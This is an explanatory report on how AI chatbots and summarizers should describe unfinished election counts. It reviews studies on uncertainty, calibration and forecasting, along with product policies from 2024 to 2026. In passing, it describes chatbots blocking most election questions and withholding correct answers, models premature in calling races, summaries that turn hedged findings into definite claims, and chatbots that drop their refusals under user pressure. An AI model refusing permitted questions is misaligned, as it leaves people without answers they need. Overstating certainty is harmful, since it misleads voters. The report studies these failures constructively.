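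Lee and colleagues then gave the models short notes, written only in words from the articles, that listed the people, places, outcome and other key facts for each event. The notes raised accuracy on questions about the order of events by up to 9.63 percentage points and improved the sorting of articles by up to 4.37 points. Summaries improved much less, by at most 0.87 points on the main measure, which counts wording shared with a reference summary.

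The gains suggest that disorganised input causes part of the problem, but they may exaggerate the benefit of organisation, because the notes also stated each event's main result, which brings a model closer to the answer. Even with the notes, models had trouble tracking the current state of a person or thing that changed over time. The largest models tested were probably much weaker than the best commercial systems of late 2026, so the study is better evidence of why a summarizer might choose an old figure than of how often today's chatbots do.

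### Noticing what isn't there

A summarizer reading a partial count has to notice which information is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a basic version of this skill. They gave models a complete text and a copy with parts removed, then asked what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalizes both missed gaps and false alarms, even though the texts were fairly short.

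That model is nearly two years old, and current ones may do much better. But the task was also easier than reading a count in one important way, because the models had the complete text for comparison. Nobody has the complete result on election night, so a summarizer would need its own list of what the count should include, such as the state's counties, the types of ballot and the expected turnout, and would have to compare the count with it.

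Models did better on AbsenceBench when a placeholder marked each gap. A results page could likewise list "Wayne County: 0 of an estimated 800,000 ballots reported" (an invented figure) instead of leaving the county out. A model can read that line like any other fact, whereas if the page omits the county, the model has to notice unprompted that the votes from Detroit, which is in Wayne County, are missing.

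### A near-tie with professional forecasters

Forecasting results suggest that AI can reason well about unfinished events, despite these failures. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points a year earlier.

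To answer a forecasting question well, a system has to find relevant evidence, estimate how the unsettled part will turn out and avoid excessive confidence. Working out what a 57,000-vote lead means when 350,000 mail ballots are outstanding takes the same skills. The best AI systems evidently have them, at least when someone builds the systems for forecasting and combines ten of them.

The result doesn't transfer directly to an ordinary chatbot on election night. Forecasting systems are explicitly asked for a probability, and a scoring rule penalizes false certainty. They can also run several searches before they answer. A person who types "who's winning michigan" doesn't ask for a probability and expects a reply within seconds. The result also averages ten systems, which hides the errors that any one of them would make.

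News can make a forecast worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that models given recent news sometimes put too much weight on the latest reports or on rumours. A chatbot that treats each new batch of votes as a trend would make the same mistake. The Metaculus result shows that the best systems now handle news well enough to match professionals on average, but they could still be weak on fast-moving counts because that average covers many subjects.

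### Ability, data or default behaviour

Several of the failures seem to come more from the data supplied than from the model. In the news test, search caused most of the errors and reading caused very few. Perplexity's results on election night 2024 suggest the same. Its election page had live maps based on AP data. According to Slashdot's *The Other Election Night Winner*, a summary of TechCrunch's coverage, the page performed strongly despite minor display problems and occasional inaccuracies in its analysis of individual states. Perplexity also avoided calling Ohio and North Carolina too soon in the test that Grok failed.

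But the companies also made different choices about when their chatbots should answer. ChatGPT directed about two million questions about results to news organisations on election day and the day after, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability*. OpenAI chose this as the default behaviour, meaning what the system does when the user gives no special instructions. It prevented false calls whether or not the model could have read the count correctly. Grok's makers evidently chose to let it answer. Because the products differed in both data and defaults, comparing them can't show whether the data or the default protected users.

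Claude's results on altered questions are better evidence that default behaviour matters. It detected 78% of the false premises, so it could often spot the problem, but it answered anyway. Apple's darts alert also looks like a failure of product design. The software had to compress several notifications into one short line, which can easily lead it to report a semi-final win as a championship win.

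Limited ability may still explain failures when a system has to track many changing totals at once, since even well-organised notes didn't solve that problem for the models in StreamBench. The smaller, cheaper models that companies often use for alerts and search summaries may have more trouble than the systems that compete on Metaculus. The difference between two products can be large, as in the news test, where GPT-4o mini scored 69%, 26 points behind Grok 4.

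An experiment with the invented election could separate the three causes. At 65% counted, the Republican leads by 57,000 votes, but the Democrat will probably win once the outstanding mail ballots are added.

| Information given to the model | Question | What a wrong or misleading answer would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Vote totals only | "Who will win?" | Too little data to answer, and a default of answering anyway |
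| Totals, number of mail ballots outstanding and how the mail has split so far | "Who will win?" | Lack of ability |
| The same full information | "Who is winning?" | A problem of default behaviour, if the model predicted the winner correctly in the previous test |

With only the totals, the best possible answer is that the result depends on the missing ballots. With the full information, the arithmetic is easy, and a current model that can compete with professional forecasters should have little difficulty. The last test is probably the most revealing, because a model could name the Republican, give both totals correctly and leave out the 350,000 ballots it had just used to predict a Democratic win.

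## Wording an uncertain, incomplete result

A good answer about an unfinished count covers how many votes are missing, which way they probably lean, and how sure that estimate is. In the invented election, 650,000 ballots have been counted and 350,000 mail ballots are missing. The best guess is that the Democrat will win 65% of the missing ballots and finish with 52.4%. If past elections suggest that the 65% could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, the Democrat will win with between 50.7% and 54.2%. If it could be anywhere from 55% to 75%, the Democrat could finish with as little as 48.9%, so the Republican might still win. The best guess is the same in both cases, so a reader would also want to know the range.

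Common phrases leave out most of this.

| Phrase | How much is missing | Which way it leans | How sure the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "65% counted" | Yes | No | No |
| "Too early to say" | No | No | No |
| "The Republican's lead will probably shrink" | No | Yes | Only roughly |
| "The Democrat has a 95% chance of winning" | No | Partly | Partly |
| "With 350,000 mail ballots left, the Democrat will probably finish with 51% to 54%" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

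A win probability combines the expected margin with the uncertainty around it. A candidate expected to get 51% of the vote can have the same chance of winning as one expected to get 55%, if the first estimate is much more precise.

### Ranges and vague words

Journalists and officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested this. The experiments covered uncertainty about existing facts, such as the number of unemployed people, not about the future. A vote count after the polls close has the same kind of uncertainty, because the votes exist but have not all been counted.

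In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment version, everyone saw an estimate of 1,484,000. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average ratings across all three topics.

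| What people saw | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure with a verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without a statistically significant loss of trust. The verbal statement reduced trust in the number by one point. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, the range did reduce trust slightly, but the verbal statement reduced it more than three times as much.

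The range also gave more information than the verbal statement, so this isn't purely a comparison of numbers with words. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean a thousand people or half a million, so it was reasonable to trust that figure less. A verbal statement with limits, such as "almost certainly between 1.4 and 1.6 million", might have done as well as the range.

The word "estimated" had almost no effect. In the third experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was as certain as people who read "by 116,000" did. The word "around" had no more effect in the fourth experiment, which used immigration figures. People's opinions on immigration affected how much they trusted the number, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

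The last experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers. One version of an article gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, another as "an estimated 3.9%", and a third added the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Only the range made readers noticeably less certain of the figure, and neither addition reduced their trust in it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of the same question using COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people. It describes a growing body of research in which openness about uncertainty does not undermine credibility.

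Readers seem to notice a range without taking in how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's sense of the uncertainty hardly changed. A summarizer that writes "between 48.9% and 55.9%" should add that the Republican could still win, because many readers won't work that out from the numbers.

In all these experiments, the stated error could go either way. The results support using ranges on election night, but they don't show how readers would react to a sentence like "this figure is probably too low", which readers need when the order of counting has a known bias.

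### How people misread a win probability

Forecasts often give a candidate's chance of winning, which many people confuse with the share of the vote. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Each person saw the favored candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. The two figures came from the same simulated polls, so an expected share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

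| What people saw | Expected vote share (average answer) | Chance of winning (average answer) |
|---|---|---|
| "55% of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87% chance of winning" | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide. Those who saw the vote share expected a near toss-up, although the candidate was a strong favorite. People understood the quantity they were shown fairly well but misjudged the other one. Adding a two-point margin of error to the vote share didn't change their answers, which fits the finding that readers pay little attention to the width of a range.

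Among people who saw only the probability of winning, 8.6% gave almost that number when estimating the vote share, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both the probability and the expected vote share. Stating both therefore helps to prevent this mistake, but people who saw both judged the chance of winning less accurately than people who saw only the probability.

A second experiment tested whether probabilities discourage voting. In a game with 1,171 players, a vote cost $1, and each player gained or lost $2 depending on whether their team won. When one team had a 70% chance of winning, players voted about 3.4 percentage points less often than when the odds were even. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect. A forecast can't reduce turnout after polls close, but on an American election night, people farther west may still be deciding whether to vote.

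FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site, criticized the research on its podcast. *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* accepted that the research couldn't show whether forecasts had decided the 2016 presidential election. After that election, the site's founder, Nate Silver, had conceded, in a passage that Washington Monthly later quoted, that people associate numbers with precision, so probabilities might not be an intuitive way to express uncertainty.

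The order of counting can also make a probability wrong. At about 8:15 p.m. on election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House, which Democrats went on to win. The figure looked like a careful statement of uncertainty, but the model had based it on unrepresentative partial counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above even and that US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. FiveThirtyEight soon changed the model to wait for projected winners.

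### The needle as a display

The New York Times's needle became notorious in 2016. Quartz's *It's okay to look at the New York Times election needle* recalls that it began election night showing an 85% chance of a Clinton victory and by 10 p.m. showed a 95% chance of a Trump victory. The needle also trembled constantly, but according to Quartz's *Those nerve-wracking New York Times dashboard fluctuations are not all real*, the forecast updated only every 30 seconds and the movement in between was random. That movement stayed within the middle half of the expected outcomes, from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

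The Times turned this jitter off for its 2017 forecasts and then let readers choose. In a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Needle of uncertainty* (2018), Nate Cohn and Josh Katz of the Times called the jitter an attempt to give abstract probabilities a tangible meaning and wrote that "switching it off only hides the uncertainty." *New York Times public editor* (2020), a column in the journalism review CJR, argued instead that the bouncing gauges of 2016 had caused only anxiety and that the Times should retire the needle.

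The dispute over the needle mixes two complaints, one about its long swing from Clinton to Trump and one about its jitter. The swing came from new results, and a forecast that hadn't moved would have been worse. Poynter (2024) points out that the needle gives probabilities well before the result is clear, whereas race callers wait until they are virtually certain. The needle will therefore sometimes favor the eventual loser, and an 85% favorite should lose about three times in twenty. The jitter is harder to defend, because viewers couldn't tell a random twitch from a county reporting its votes. A shaded band on the dial would have shown the same range without moving.

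In *Election Night 2026*, the forecaster G. Elliott Morris (2026) gave each midterm race a projected final margin with a 95% range and showed the chance of winning separately. The model treats the reported votes as fixed and projects only the rest. It doesn't extend the running total, because the outstanding votes "often lean differently from the votes counted first".

### Whether an AI's confidence means anything

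If a chatbot describes the same estimate as "likely" at 10:00 and "very likely" at 10:05, readers may assume that new votes have arrived. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models for this kind of inconsistency. Each model was given 100 numbers representing a forecast, such as the risk of a flood, and asked for one phrase for how likely the event was and one for how certain the forecast was. GPT-5.4 chose the same phrases every time it saw the same numbers. When a small DeepSeek model saw the same numbers twice, its phrases for certainty matched only about half the time.

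The researchers also scored whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with 1 as the best score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on how likely the event was but only 0.37 on how sure the forecast was, and no other model did better on either task. All nine models defaulted to phrases such as "somewhat certain", however precise or vague the forecast was. Giving them the key statistics directly didn't help, so they seem to have difficulty choosing the words.

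Part of the low score may come from the test. Climate scientists have published a scale that links "very likely" to a range of probabilities, but there is no equally familiar rule for how narrow a forecast must be to count as "highly certain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same answers by the spread of the forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood. An AI summarizer would do better to give a range than to describe its certainty with an adverb.

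*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state how confident they were in each answer. The models were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105.

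Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly new model, scored 0.367. Within each company's range, the larger models' stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. This is a concern because many news alerts and search summaries rely on small models.

On harder tasks, even the best models' stated confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked leading models from six companies questions about invented financial documents. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points when the relevant files were mixed in with irrelevant ones. Sánchez writes that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Looking for the latest total among forty older articles is a similar task.

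In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it succeeded about 10% of the time. The design somewhat exaggerates the problem, because selecting conjectures by the model's confidence favors those on which it was most overconfident. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the near-tie between AI systems and professional forecasters on Metaculus, unless calibration depends heavily on the kind of question. Nobody seems to have measured calibration on partial vote counts, so a chatbot's "I'm 90% sure" about an election shouldn't carry much weight yet.

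### Caveats that disappear in a summary

A summarizer may drop a source's uncertainty even when the source words it well. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for three changes: dropping a quantity ("many patients" becomes "patients"), moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into advice. In a separate comparison with summaries by medical experts, the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing such broad claims.

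Asking for accuracy often made summaries more likely to contain broad claims. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a plain request, and 80 after an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. That instruction raised DeepSeek's count from 46 to 87 but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31 to 24. A broad claim isn't always a mistake, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, and companies have since replaced these models. But changing the past tense to the present matters a good deal in election news. A summary that turns "Rogers led at midnight" into "Rogers leads" can be false by breakfast, even though the original statement remains true.

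Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, asked three models to summarize 1,200 medical documents or rewrite them for patients, then checked what happened to hedged phrases such as "possible pneumonia". Among the findings that still appeared in the models' output, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. They turned roughly two in five into definite statements and very rarely added doubt.

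When Du and colleagues told the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the best summaries preserved the right level of certainty 63% of the time, up from about 45%. Rewriting for patients remained worse than summarizing for doctors, which suggests that chatbots may also lose uncertainty when they simplify election news. The rates are rough because software did the matching and human reviewers judged only 82% of the sampled labels correct. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could name the level of certainty correctly 78% of the time when asked directly, so, as with the false premises in the news test, a model can recognize a problem and still leave it out of its answer.

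AI summaries may be especially likely to drop informal warnings. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that AI summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to lose conversational hedges but kept more formal ones more often. On election night, reporters often phrase warnings conversationally, as in "I'd be a bit careful here, we haven't really seen Detroit yet".

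No experiment appears to have tested how readers react to hedged AI answers about an unfinished count. The BBC study is the closest, and suggests that giving a specific range would reduce trust only slightly. But readers may react differently to a chatbot than to the BBC, particularly if every answer ends with the same disclaimer.

### Michigan's Senate race, reworded

The 2024 race between Elissa Slotkin and Mike Rogers, in which the early leader fell behind and then won, illustrates these choices. The 15% share of votes counted at 9 p.m. is an assumption. The midnight share of 46% comes from the presidential count in Pantazi's article, on the assumption that the Senate count had reached the same stage.

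| | 9 p.m. | Midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | "Slotkin surges to a commanding 13-point lead as Michigan turns against Rogers." | "Rogers comes back to overtake Slotkin, whose 13-point lead has collapsed." |
| Vague | "It is too early to say who will win." | "The race is close, and things could change as more votes come in." |
| Informative | "At 9 p.m., Slotkin led by 13 points with about 15% of the expected vote counted. Many of those were probably mail and early ballots, which have tended to favor Democrats, so her lead is likely to shrink. Rogers needs just over 51% of the remaining votes to catch up, and either candidate could still win." | "At midnight, Rogers led by 3 points with about 46% of the expected vote counted. Slotkin needs just over 51% of the remaining votes to catch up. Michigan's late votes favored Democrats by more than that in 2020, but the state has since changed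 its counting rules, so this may not happen again. AP has not called the race." |

"Led" replaces "surges", "comes back" and "overtakes". Nobody in Michigan voted between 9 p.m. and midnight except people still in line when the polls closed, so neither candidate could gain or lose support. "Overtakes" is the least bad of the three, because Rogers's running total did pass Slotkin's, but "moved ahead in the count" describes this without suggesting that Rogers caused it. "Collapsed" has the same fault, and also makes an ordinary change in the mix of ballots sound like a disaster or a crime.

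Instead of calling a lead "commanding", a summary can state the share of the remaining vote that the trailing candidate needs. With 15% counted, Rogers could erase a 13-point deficit by winning 51.1% of the remaining two-party vote. With 46% counted, Slotkin needed 51.3% to erase a 3-point deficit. The 13-point lead was therefore slightly easier to overturn than the 3-point lead.

The informative version drops "As Michigan turns against Rogers" because the phrase gives a political cause for a lead that probably came from the order of counting. It attributes the lead to that order instead, and includes the word "probably" because the totals alone don't show which ballots officials have counted.

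"Too early to say" would be equally true with 1% or 60% of the vote counted. The replacement gives the amount still uncounted and the reason the lead will probably shrink. "Things could change" leaves out the weak evidence available at midnight about the direction of the change. The informative version gives the evidence from 2020 and the reason to doubt it, so readers can see that the late votes might help Slotkin without taking that as a prediction. "Come in" is also removed because officials already had nearly all the ballots and only had to count them.

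Neither informative version gives a percentage chance of winning, because that would need a model of the remaining vote. A chatbot that made up "70%" would be claiming precision it didn't have. If it has a published projection, it can give the chance of winning with the expected margin and its range, and name the forecaster.

These versions are too long for a phone alert, but a lock screen has room for "Midnight: Rogers +3, 46% counted. Slotkin needs 51% of the rest. No AP call." This leaves out which way the uncounted votes lean, but in Michigan that was the least certain part. The time comes first because the alert may still be on the screen at 7 a.m., when the numbers will have changed.

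## What an AI summarizer should do

An AI system that reads the count correctly must still decide how much of it to report. The argument for restraint has four premises: early totals mislead in predictable ways, readers treat a summary as a final result, reversals make people suspicious, and an AI summary has more reach or authority than a results table.

### How strong is the argument for restraint?

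Early totals tilt in a consistent direction in many states. By itself, that is a reason to tell readers more, because a summarizer can correct a predictable error. But forecasters usually know the direction of the tilt better than its size. At midnight in Michigan's 2024 Senate race, a correction based on the state's 2020 presidential count would have been about four times too large.

Whether readers take a summary as a verdict is mostly guesswork. Americans have watched leads change on election night for decades, and many surely know that "leads" doesn't mean "has won". But people confuse a candidate's chance of winning with the expected vote share, even when the figure is clearly labeled. Most of the chatbot users in Pew's October survey were checking something they had heard or read elsewhere. Some of them may let the chatbot settle the question, in which case its wording matters a great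 deal, while others may treat it as one more source.

The premise that reversals are linked to suspicion has the best evidence, from the experiments by Vaz and colleagues. But how politicians respond to a reversal may matter more. According to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026), an Arizona county official told fellow Republicans the day after the midterms that election denialism had to stop. Officials and researchers were watching to see whether Trump would blame fraud or accept ordinary explanations, such as poor campaign messages. A chatbot can't influence that choice or prevent a reversal that will be on television. It can explain the reversal in advance, so this premise is a weak reason for it to stay silent.

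The premise that AI adds reach or authority has the least evidence. In a poll reported by caucusai, 58% of registered voters said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 62% said they would rely on Google Search, where they may see an AI summary. Voting Monitor cites an estimate that about one in seven voters used AI for election information in 2024. Even a small group can decide a close election, as caucusai points out, but most people have already voted by the time there is a count to summarize.

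There is even less evidence on authority. A fair test would give randomly chosen groups the same partial count as a table, a news paragraph or a chatbot's answer, and ask each group who will win. A table isn't neutral either. According to Google's help page, its results feature lists candidates by their share of the counted ballots, which puts the early leader at the top. A chatbot that mentioned the mail ballots still to be counted could well mislead people less than such a table.

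Many of the reasons for an AI summarizer to be careful hold even if AI is no more dangerous than a table of results, because a newspaper that printed "won" too early would also be wrong. A special rule for AI, such as staying silent while every news site shows the count, makes sense only if AI is more dangerous than a table.

### Four answers to "Who is winning?"

The table shows how a summarizer could respond in the invented election when officials have counted 650,000 ballots and the Democrat is behind but likely to win.

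| Response | Example | Best case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline and redirect | "Please check AP or your state's election office." | It can't name the wrong winner | The question, and any rumor behind it, goes unanswered |
| Relay the tally | "The Republican leads by 353,500 votes to 296,500." | It is correct and easy to check | It suggests the wrong winner |
| Relay the tally with context | "The Republican leads by 57,000 votes, but about 350,000 mail ballots are left. The Democrat needs 58% of them and has won 65% of the mail so far." | Readers can see why the lead may not last | It needs data that may be missing or wrong |
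| Project the result | "The Democrat will probably win by about 48,000 votes." | It answers the question most people mean | A mistake would be confident and hard for readers to detect |

### Declining and redirecting

In 2024, ChatGPT encouraged people who asked about election results to check news sources such as AP and Reuters, or their state or local election board, according to OpenAI (2024).

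The boundary did not always hold. When Fortune (2024) asked ChatGPT's search tool about recent polling results on Election Day, the tool cautioned that it might not have the latest updates and pointed to the same kinds of sources. When the reporter asked how polls were doing in the swing states, the tool gave an overview of the polling, citing only Business Insider for specific information.

Microsoft's Copilot had a similar problem on a larger scale. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes a test that collected nearly 600,000 answers from four models around three German state elections in September 2024. Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions in August and about 80% after the researchers reported the gaps to Microsoft. But it blocked questions about parties and candidates less often, in some cases only 2% of them. Someone who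 rewords a blocked question and gets an answer may reasonably assume that the answer passed a safety check.

Blocking election questions makes more sense for systems that often get them wrong. Only about 5% to 10% of the answers Copilot gave contained clear factual errors, so most of its refusals probably withheld a correct answer. Google's Gemini model was wrong 45% of the time before the first two elections and 60% before the third. The researchers could see this only because they used the model's API, where the chatbot's safeguards didn't apply. Ordinary users rarely saw those errors because the Gemini chatbot blocked nearly all election questions.

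Refusing all election questions looks like a worse policy as models improve. Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* contrasts Grok, which answered and relied heavily on media sources, with Gemini, which rarely responded on such topics. Grok's premature calls in Ohio and North Carolina are a counterexample, but they support a rule about the word "won" rather than a ban on election questions.

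A vague answer can also fail to correct a rumor. In the Proof News test, ChatGPT did not identify any of the five false claims as false. Asked about Haitian migrants voting illegally in Georgia, it wrote that such a claim "would require thorough investigation by election officials and law enforcement", which makes the claim sound unresolved. Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, answered that Russian influence actors had created the video behind the rumor. The technology could evidently debunk the claim, so ChatGPT was probably vague because of a product choice or a gap in its search.

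A summarizer that redirects voters should also send them somewhere useful. States United found in 2026 that ChatGPT mentioned the voter's state election website in 39.4% of its responses and Google's AI in 55.6%. AlgorithmWatch argues that chatbots should guide people to reliable information written by humans rather than summarize it themselves, and that a generic reminder to check the facts is no real safeguard. That is good advice for a system without live data, but one that has the current count can give it along with the link.

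### Relaying the tally

By 2026, OpenAI and Google had moved from avoiding live results to supplying them. ChatGPT shows live AP counts for the United States and Brazil, and OpenAI leaves certified results to election officials. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced real-time AP results in Google Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT also receives race calls. In Associated Press' *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026), the agency agrees to provide "vote count results data" through the 2028 general election but does not list race calls. The release does mention that AP declares winners, and AP's David Scott looked forward to OpenAI's tools telling people "who Americans have picked to lead the nation", which would be difficult with counts alone. If the feed has no calls, ChatGPT has to find them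 by searching the web. It would be dangerous for ChatGPT to infer a winner from the tally instead, and neither company's announcement rules this out.

Google's results feature uses AP's calls, at least for the running total of House and Senate seats. Its help page, apparently written for the 2024 campaign, also describes an estimate of how much of the vote officials have counted. AP bases that estimate on turnout in recent elections, advance voting and early returns. The page doesn't mention which types of ballot are in the count, so a chatbot that received only these fields could report that an estimated 65% of the vote had been counted, but not that most of the counted votes were cast on Election Day.

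Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner in Claude for questions about registration, polling places, dates and ballots. The banner doesn't cover results, so Claude depends on web search for them. In a test with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. The other answers would have come from training data that predates the election. But the published examples all ask who the candidates are, and "Who is winning?" may trigger a search more reliably.

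After a model searches, its answer depends on which pages it picks. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read about the Senate races and found that Grok favored the New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia. A vote total that a volunteer has copied into Wikipedia can be out of date even when its source is current.

The smaller companies disclosed less. *Voter's Helper* reports that Perplexity corrected many early mistakes in its 2024 election hub, including some in candidate profiles. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that the hub was inactive in June. It also found no clear elections policy at xAI, which makes Grok, and no update from Microsoft. Any of these companies could have changed its approach before November.

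AI companies' public statements don't reliably show what users get. In the Washington Post's test of more than 3,000 AI-written voter guides, Schaul and Duncan found that the partnerships OpenAI and Anthropic had publicized did not prevent significant errors. Google said that AI Overviews don't appear on news searches, but the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group, analyzed more than 17,000 search results from 2025 and found the practice "more complex".

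### Adding the missing ballots

A tally with context is more useful than a bare tally because the same wording can give different guidance in elections that look alike. The table compares the two invented elections after officials have counted all the Election Day votes and 50,000 mail ballots. The elections differ only in how the mail ballots split.

| | Mail splits 65 to 35 | Mail splits 55 to 45 |
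|---|---|---|
| Republican share so far | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Share of the remaining ballots the Democrat needs | 58.1% | 59.6% |
| Democrat's share of the mail so far | 65% | 55% |
| Eventual winner | Democrat | Republican |

These races look the same if you see only the Republican's share. Comparing what the Democrat needs with what the Democrat has been getting shows how they differ, and readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

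The drawback is that the summarizer depends more on data. If the feed doesn't give ballot types, it may assume that late votes help Democrats, which would have been wrong in Ohio in 2024. Even a correct note can sound partisan. A Republican may read "The Republican's lead will probably shrink" as wishful thinking, so the summarizer should give the number of missing ballots and the reason before the forecast.

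Some results pages already show roughly how many votes are still uncounted. Akashic's *Live results*, from a small independent site, describes a bar with a solid section for counted votes and a faint hatched section for a cautious upper estimate of those remaining. The bar is meant to explain why nobody has called the race yet. A chatbot can give much the same information in one sentence.

### Projecting the winner

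The best AI systems can forecast well, so a ban on projections may come to look overcautious, but their accuracy depends on having good information. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) put the same questions to ten chatbots two weeks before the vote. After reading polls and betting markets, all ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win the House and the Senate. Without the polls, six expected Republicans to keep the Senate. The ten had also read much the same few websites, so their agreement was little stronger evidence than a single forecast.

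Evertune, a marketing company, found that none of the six AI products it tested would forecast a winner. Wheeler tested several of the same brands with instructions to give one answer and not hedge. A chatbot that refuses to forecast may therefore stop refusing once the user insists.

Errors in a chatbot's election-night projections are also harder to catch, because each projection is private. When AP or a television network makes a bad call, everyone sees it, and the organization has to withdraw it in public. A chatbot might tell one user that the Democrat will win and another that the Republican will, and nobody would compare the two answers.

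For now, the best default is to report the tally with context. If a summarizer can't get a current total and the share counted, it should decline and link to a page that has them. It can also relay a named forecaster's projection, including the range. It shouldn't produce its own projection until someone has tested its probabilities on partial counts.

### Publishing nothing until the count ends

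The Bochum researchers suggested that officials release no totals until they have counted every ballot. Unlike any change in wording, this would remove the cause of the problem, because there would be no early leader who could later fall behind.

The usual objection to staying silent is that rumors spread in the meantime. Before the 2020 election, TechYes (2020) noted that votes arriving days after the polls closed would give unverified stories "plenty of time to spread" on YouTube and Google Search. Twitter responded to the expected wait with a banner about delayed results and mail voting, and Facebook was adding its own alert. The loss of trust in the Arizona experiment and the accusations after Bolivia's interrupted count seem to support the objection.

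None of this evidence shows that withholding results is worse than publishing a misleading lead. The Arizona participants saw no running totals, and Bolivia's authority stopped publishing results partway through the count. A direct test would show one group the running totals, another the totals with an explanation, and a third nothing until the count ended.

The practical objections seem stronger. Americans count their votes in thousands of local offices, where party observers watch, so campaigns would have some figures, or could pretend to. The public would have no official total to check a candidate's claim to be ahead against. Published totals also help outsiders spot errors such as the one in Volusia County in 2000.

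Waiting until officials have counted a fixed share of the vote also works badly, because the percentage doesn't show whether the count includes each kind of ballot and each kind of place. In the invented election, a 50% threshold would hide the early updates and then show the Republican 12 points ahead. Hiding the wrong leader entirely would take a threshold of about 84%. In Michigan's 2024 Senate race, a 40% threshold would probably have hidden Slotkin's lead at 9 p.m. and shown Rogers's lead at midnight, although Slotkin won.

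If only one AI company declined to summarize early results, it would achieve very little. News sites would still show the early lead, and readers would lose only the chatbot's explanation of it. Election officials should therefore decide whether to delay publishing results.

### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that don't

Many of the parts for a safer summarizer are available, but mostly outside the chatbots.

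| Safeguard | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No "won" without a named race call | AP's calls and its explanations of some of them | A check that blocks the word when no call is on file |
| Outstanding vote | AP's estimated share counted, which Google displays | A required field, with a range, in every answer |
| Ballot type | Data for some places, which modelers already use | A required field in feeds for AI systems |
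| Past lean of each place | The 41-state record from Axios and academic studies of 2020 | A record that expires when a state changes its rules |
| Time stamps | Results pages that refresh about every minute | The time of the count and of the answer, side by side |
| Visible corrections | A research method for repairing summaries | A public note on every corrected answer or alert |
| Human review | People who make AP's race calls | Review of alerts and standard answers |
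| Replay test | Similar tests of nowcasts and election models | A test of what a summarizer writes after each update |

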